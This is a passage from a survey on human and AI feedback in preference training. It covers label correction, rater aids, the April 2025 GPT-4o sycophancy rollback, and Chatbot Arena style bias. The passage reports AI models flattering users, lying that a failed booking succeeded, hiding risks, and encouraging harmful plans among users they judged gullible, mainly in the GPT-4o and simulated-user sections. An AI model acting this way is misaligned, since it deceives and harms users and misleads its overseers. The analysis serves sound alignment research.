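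If this explanation is right, accurate human labels matter more for preferences than for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. A student model that has learned from text what a positive review looks like can override a bad label, but it has less basis for overriding a label that reflects a rater's personal preference. Similarly, ICM could not discover an invented rater's preference for poems about the sun.

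But the raters' choices are also the standard used to score the student. If the raters favoured confident or flattering answers, a student would have to learn that preference to recover the whole gap. Some of the missing 90% could therefore be rater errors that the student was better off not learning.

Weak supervision by people may also be less safe than these experiments suggest. Burns and colleagues note that large models learn from human text to predict what people will say, so they may copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors. Pretraining text also contains human answers to many of the test tasks, and it might be harder for a model to draw on knowledge that no person has written down.

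### Later tests on preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether a student model that beats its supervisor on one preference dataset also does so on others. They trained small reward models (the supervisors) on half of a dataset, used them to label the other half, and trained models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on those labels. When tested on the same dataset, the students often did about as well as models trained on the original labels. On other datasets that covered the same quality, such as helpfulness, the students did not reliably beat their supervisors.

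Their results also show a weakness in the usual measure, which can produce extreme values when the supervisor and the ceiling model are almost equally accurate. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. If the supervisor scored 70.0% and the ceiling model 70.2%, for example, a student at 73.0% would have recovered 1,500%.

Le and colleagues suspect that weak labels pull a student's internal activity towards peculiarities of one dataset, so they added a penalty for moving that activity away from where it started. The penalized students had the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one case, the student's lead over its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset rose from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The penalty didn't always work. A student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but fell 2.61 points behind it on Anthropic's helpfulness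 data.

This suggests that a model's earlier judgment is often worth protecting from weak labels, though that judgment may not be a base model's. The Llama student had already been post-trained, so the penalty also preserved whatever it had learned from earlier feedback.

### AI feedback in place of human feedback

Developers also replace raters with AI judges. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a list of written principles. Burns and colleagues point out that this method still begins with a phase of RLHF, so it doesn't remove human ratings entirely. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general method as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that an AI judge does. Its success then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and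 how any difference between them affects the trained model.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that human and AI feedback gave comparable overall results for summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, although the two could still have led to different errors. AI feedback also improved on supervised fine-tuning when the judge was the same model the researchers were about to train. Those labels contained no judgments from outside the model, so the improvement suggests that the feedback elicited judgment the model already had.

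A more recent experiment appears to contradict this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with a reward model and added preference pairs from public datasets, after either AI models or people had checked the labels. When AI models checked them, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. When people checked them, the score was 2.3 points above the starting model's. The researchers work for the company that released the reward models.

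Their next experiment may explain the difference, because it varied the help that the human annotators received.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also an AI-written account of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol for checking | 74.2 | 3.2 |

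Each row is based on a different set of pairs. Reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain in the first row may not be real. Unaided human labels were therefore little better than AI labels in these experiments. The large gain came when annotators had to look up facts and have an assistant run code before deciding. Lee and colleagues' finding that AI and human feedback perform alike is compatible with this if their raters worked without such checks.

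*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test for deciding whether a model may replace annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how closely the model and that annotator match the rest. If the model does better in at least half of these comparisons, its use is considered justified. This is a sensible standard when the aim is to predict the group but, like other tests based on agreement, it doesn't show who judges better.

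### Critiques that help raters find errors

Some errors are hard for raters to find even with plenty of time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. People had inserted bugs into the code, so the researchers knew where they were. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task, so they are unlikely to have missed bugs by rushing. They had experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the subject the code dealt with.

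The contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people. This preference is weaker evidence of quality, because CriticGPT was trained partly with RLHF and could have learned to write critiques that merely sound convincing.

Counting the inserted bugs a critic catches doesn't measure its false alarms, since a critic that objected to every line would catch every bug. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, 20 have a serious bug. A rater working alone catches 8 of the bugs and wrongly rejects 4 sound programs, making 16 mistakes. A critic finds 17 of the bugs but also reports bugs in 24 sound programs. The rater would make 27 mistakes by believing every report, but only 9 by investigating the reports and dismissing 18 of the 24 false ones.

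A critic therefore helps most when checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This is often true of code, where a rater can run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. It is less often true of moral advice, where a rater has no comparable way to test the criticism that an answer ignores a duty to one's family. Sharing a critic can also give many raters the same blind spots, which a majority vote can't correct.

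### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A developer with many AI labels and a few human ones could simply mix them. The human labels then have little influence, and any bias in the AI labels remains. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead use the human labels to measure the AI judge's errors. On the pairs that people have labelled, they compute the DPO loss twice, once with each kind of label, and subtract the difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set:

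$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI}}^{\text{checked}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{checked}}\right)$$

The same idea works for a percentage. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 similar pairs that people also label, the judge chooses the longer answer 72% of the time and people choose it 57% of the time. The judge overrates length by 15 percentage points, and subtracting these from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 55% for the large set. The human labels alone would have given 57%, because the longer answers in the small sample happened to be slightly better.

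In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated AI labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. They also ran a test with a real AI judge, using a small Qwen model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The table shows how often an AI evaluator preferred each trained model's answers to comparison answers.

| Test | Before preference training | Labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels correct |
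|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, flipped labels | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels when the errors were random flips, and about 60% when they were the small model's real mistakes. Random flips are easier to correct because they aren't systematically biased.

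The researchers compared their method with training on the mixture and on all the correct labels, but not with training on the correct 20% alone, so the AI labels may have added little. In the simplest version of the percentage example, people split evenly between the two answers and the judge's errors fall equally on both sides. The correction is then more precise than the human labels alone only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 25% of pairs. At 10% disagreement, each human label used with the correction is worth about two and a half used alone. Disagreement was 40% in the experiments with flipped labels and about 38% with the small Qwen judge. Both rates are above 25%, which is why the missing comparison matters, although this is only a rough guide because DPO is more complicated than estimating a percentage.

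### Choosing which comparisons people see

Human labels are more useful for some comparisons than for others. Liu and colleagues report how often different labels agreed with human judgments, with separate figures for objective pairs (such as those about code or facts) and subjective pairs.

| Source of the label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
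| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| AI models guided by human-labelled examples, with human checks | 93% | 84% |

Replacing an AI label with a human one raises agreement with the reference judgments by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. With 500 pairs of each kind and a budget for 500 human labels, about 720 of the 1,000 labels should agree with the reference judgments if people label the objective pairs and AI models label the rest. If people label the subjective pairs instead, the total should rise to about 755. The last row would measure the value of the combined method more fairly if the reference judgments came from people who had not used the same protocol.

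A developer can also choose which individual pairs people review. *RLTHF* trains a reward model on labels from a general-purpose AI model. It then uses the reward model's scores on those same pairs to find the labels most likely to be wrong, and people review only those. The paper reports accuracy comparable to full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. But the method looks for labels that don't fit the rest. If the AI model consistently prefers flattering answers, the reward model will learn that preference too, and labels favouring those answers will look correct. Sending people a small random sample as well would give them a chance to notice the preference.

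Liu and colleagues look for weak points by testing the reward model on pairs that people have already labelled. If the model gives probability $p$ to the answer people chose, the number of similar pairs they select for new labels is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A pair that the model gets wrong leads to eight new pairs, a pair it gets right with 60% confidence leads to four, and a pair it gets right with 90% confidence leads to one. AI models then label the new pairs after reading similar examples with human labels. These human examples raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without them, so one careful human label can improve many AI labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced no improvement over the starting reward model.

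Differences in confidence between models might also show where to ask people. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) count how many of a strong model's errors were made confidently on pairs where its weak supervisor was unsure. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, these are pairs where the weak model gave the human choice a probability between 40% and 60% and the strong model gave it less than 40%. The researchers call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure involves no intent to deceive. It was more common when the strong model's scores varied more widely.

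A developer can identify pairs on which the weak model is unsure and the strong model is confident before anyone labels them. Human labels on these pairs would be informative, but a single label shouldn't be treated as conclusive. The researchers count a strong model as wrong whenever it contradicts the human label, and raters often disagree on HH-RLHF, one of their two datasets. Some of the confident answers counted as errors may therefore be raters' mistakes, so these pairs are good candidates for several raters or a careful check.

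### Tastes, cultures and current circumstances

For some questions, better checking can't replace asking the person concerned, because old text doesn't show what a user wants today or whether a clinic changed its rules last week.

Even with examples of a person's earlier choices, a language model may not predict later ones reliably. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model used each buyer's earlier choices between pairs of descriptions to predict that buyer's later ones. It was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it did better than chance for 79.2% of the buyers. According to the paper, this accuracy is useful for preliminary checks but too low to replace human evaluation. Some of the errors may have occurred because the buyers themselves chose inconsistently.

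Most preference datasets can't show whose tastes a model is learning. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) addresses this by linking every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants come from varied places and backgrounds, and include census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. The prompts deliberately include contested values and cultural disputes, and the researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer. Liu and colleagues instead asked annotators to follow preset criteria, which they acknowledge may miss minority preferences. Their protocol suits questions with checkable answers, while PRISM can show that two groups want different things. But all of PRISM's participants speak English, so it can't represent many of the cultures whose views are scarce in English text.

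Recruiting more varied raters doesn't help if they all choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, argues that existing methods of collecting preferences can't learn some of them. To see how this could happen, suppose users ask whether to move home to care for a parent, and 98% of a model's answers put the user's career first while 2% put family duty first. Two randomly drawn answers will differ on this point only 3.9% of the time, so about 39 of 1,000 comparisons let a rater express a view on it. In the rest, a rater who cares most about family duty has to choose by tone or length. A developer who always showed one answer of each kind would learn about this preference from all 1,000.

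The original 2% may come from pretraining or from earlier feedback that made the model's answers more alike. In either case, random pairs from the same model give raters little chance to change it. Community Alignment treats the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, after which developers still have to decide which ones a model should act on.

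## Evidence from deployed assistants

Companies that run popular assistants can collect far more judgments than any experiment, because users rate replies as they read them. ChatGPT users, for example, click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, OpenAI used these clicks to help train an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

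### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a much fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The blogger Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", welcomed the detail in the second.

OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers from people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

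Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A new signal can have this effect without being especially strong. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher (these numbers are invented). If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores 0.25 points higher overall. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with an optimization strength of 5, a model that flattered users 20% of the time before training would do so about 0.2% of the time after training on the primary signal alone, and 47% of the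 time after training on the equal mix. OpenAI's posts do not give the real weights.

### Why OpenAI released it and then withdrew it

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used test questions and involved no users, generally looked good. So did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. However, some of the staff who spend time talking with each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as wrong.

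The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. It had trained the update to win the same kind of approval, so if users preferred flattery, a more flattering model would have scored better on both the reward and the test.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI reports that the new instructions removed much of the harm. If so, the model could still answer more candidly when told to, and the training had mainly changed its default behaviour.

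Human feedback thus helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging one reply to their own question, often before they know how the advice will turn out. The expert testers talked with the model at length and knew the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so they could notice a pattern across replies that each seemed pleasant. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement most when they rate answers to their own prompts, though the users and testers differed in many other ways.

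The testers deserve only part of the credit, because they didn't identify the fault and their doubts didn't stop the release. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about models that turn out well, so we can't tell how reliable those doubts are as a warning.

The episode is weak evidence of how much harm the clicks did. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not described a version of the update trained without the clicks. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Human feedback had already influenced the earlier GPT-4o that the update started from, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how the base model would have judged. OpenAI also published no sycophancy rates for either version.

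Public failures also don't show how often user feedback makes an assistant worse, because companies have less reason to write at length about updates that feedback improved or about harm that nobody noticed. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the same signal probably corrects many ordinary mistakes.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users to isolate the effect of user feedback. They started from the post-trained version of Llama-3-8B, which mostly behaved well, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. They used a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples, because a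 thumbs-up doesn't compare two answers to the same prompt.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error, which the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip |
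| Advice about a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it at first | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The booking results match the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which raters reward a model for hiding its failures from them.

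In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, which suggested that users in the smaller group were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users belonged to this group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. The same thing happened when the two groups' profiles differed in ways other than gullibility.

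A developer who looks at averages could easily miss this. Suppose 98% of users get the same replies as before and approve of 80% of them, while approval among the other 2% rises from 50% to 90% because the model now encourages them. Overall approval rises from 79.4% to 80.2%, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

Standard tests didn't reliably detect the harmful behaviour either. The harmful models often scored about the same on the sycophancy benchmarks of Sharma and colleagues as they had before training. Mixing in safety data, including HH-RLHF, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying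 about its bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

These are corruptions by almost any standard, and the comparison with the same model before training isolates the effect of training. But Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how common such feedback is. They call the risky-advice setting unrealistic and argue only that a small minority of real users might respond in similar ways. They did not test whether real users' clicks would be consistent enough for a model to learn from.

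They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. The exception is when annotators rate their own conversations with the model, as the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF did.

### What Chatbot Arena voters prefer

Public leaderboards offer evidence about what real users prefer. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers, who have published as LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, fit the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, assigning one score to each AI model rather than to each answer.

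LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presents a way to separate a model's strength from its style. With a single style feature, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much that difference sways voters. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers divided by their total length, then put on a normalized scale. Twenty extra words therefore matter much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one.

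LMSYS included length, lists, headers and bold text in the same regression. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one unit on the normalized scale would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the raters' apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

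Adjusting for style changed the rankings considerably:

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

These models are now old, but the ranks show how much style can raise a small model's position. The adjustment may, however, remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. LMSYS warns that longer answers can also be better ones, for example when a model works through a reasoning problem step by step.

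User preferences also varied with tone in a 2025 analysis by Arena, which used a Gemini model to classify the tone of answers. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask chatbots to insult them. This analysis is also observational, so enthusiastic answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

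Models can easily learn a preference for style from ratings. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data towards a format was enough to introduce a significant bias. Some leaderboards now try to remove such effects from their rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

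When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison). LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (also quoted in Willison), then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

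LMArena also tested the ordinary version of Maverick, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder.

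The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning a model for voters can greatly improve its rank. These reports don't compare the versions' accuracy, so they don't show whether the tuning also damaged the model's judgment. The experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis as well as formatting, so at least part of its appeal came from style.

A developer can also raise its leaderboard rank by testing many versions and publishing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 10 points, chance alone would make the highest score about 20 points too high on average.

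In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organizers estimate the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and point out that it disappears as new votes arrive after release. They also object that the critics' simulation of larger gains used an arbitrary amount of variation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about those gains, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

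New votes remove an advantage due to luck but not one due to a style that voters prefer. LMArena argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. Its earlier work on style weakens this argument, because a model can gain votes by writing longer answers. Willison complained that the organizers' first replies had not addressed the incentive to submit dozens of versions and publish only the best score.

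Singh and colleagues also tested what a model gains from training on leaderboard data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on three data mixtures and compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
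| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's answers became much more competitive, while its score on academic questions fell slightly. LMArena points out that GPT-4o, not people, chose the winners. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, so the model may have become better at the kinds of request that Arena users make. The experiment shows that success on such prompts can rise without a gain in academic knowledge, but it doesn't show that human votes caused the rise.

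Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its rankings. LMArena has said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the new model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

### Ratings alongside written principles and automated tests

OpenAI's posts also describe how it divided the work of judging a model in spring 2025. People wrote some example answers, rated replies with a click, compared answers in trials and talked with new models before release. The Model Spec set out the intended behaviour, and offline tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. The posts don't specify which reward signals came from people and which from other models.

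The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update, but the written principle had little effect without a test of whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. These promises would have given the expert testers more influence in April. Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed most of the harm, which suggests that the new tests will need to cover conversations like those the model trained on.

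OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people discover a mistake later, such as a trip that was never booked. It would help less with flattering personal advice, since Cheng and colleagues found that people trust such advice and want more of it. The company also planned to offer a choice of several default personalities. This would accommodate different tastes, but it could also let users choose the flattery that the rollback had removed.

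Other developers have moved some of this judging from people to AI systems. Anthropic did this with Constitutional AI, and the OLMo 3 and Tülu-3 teams did it with their preference labels. So when a company's new assistant flatters users more or less than the old one, outsiders can't attribute the change to human raters unless the company discloses which signals it changed and by how much.
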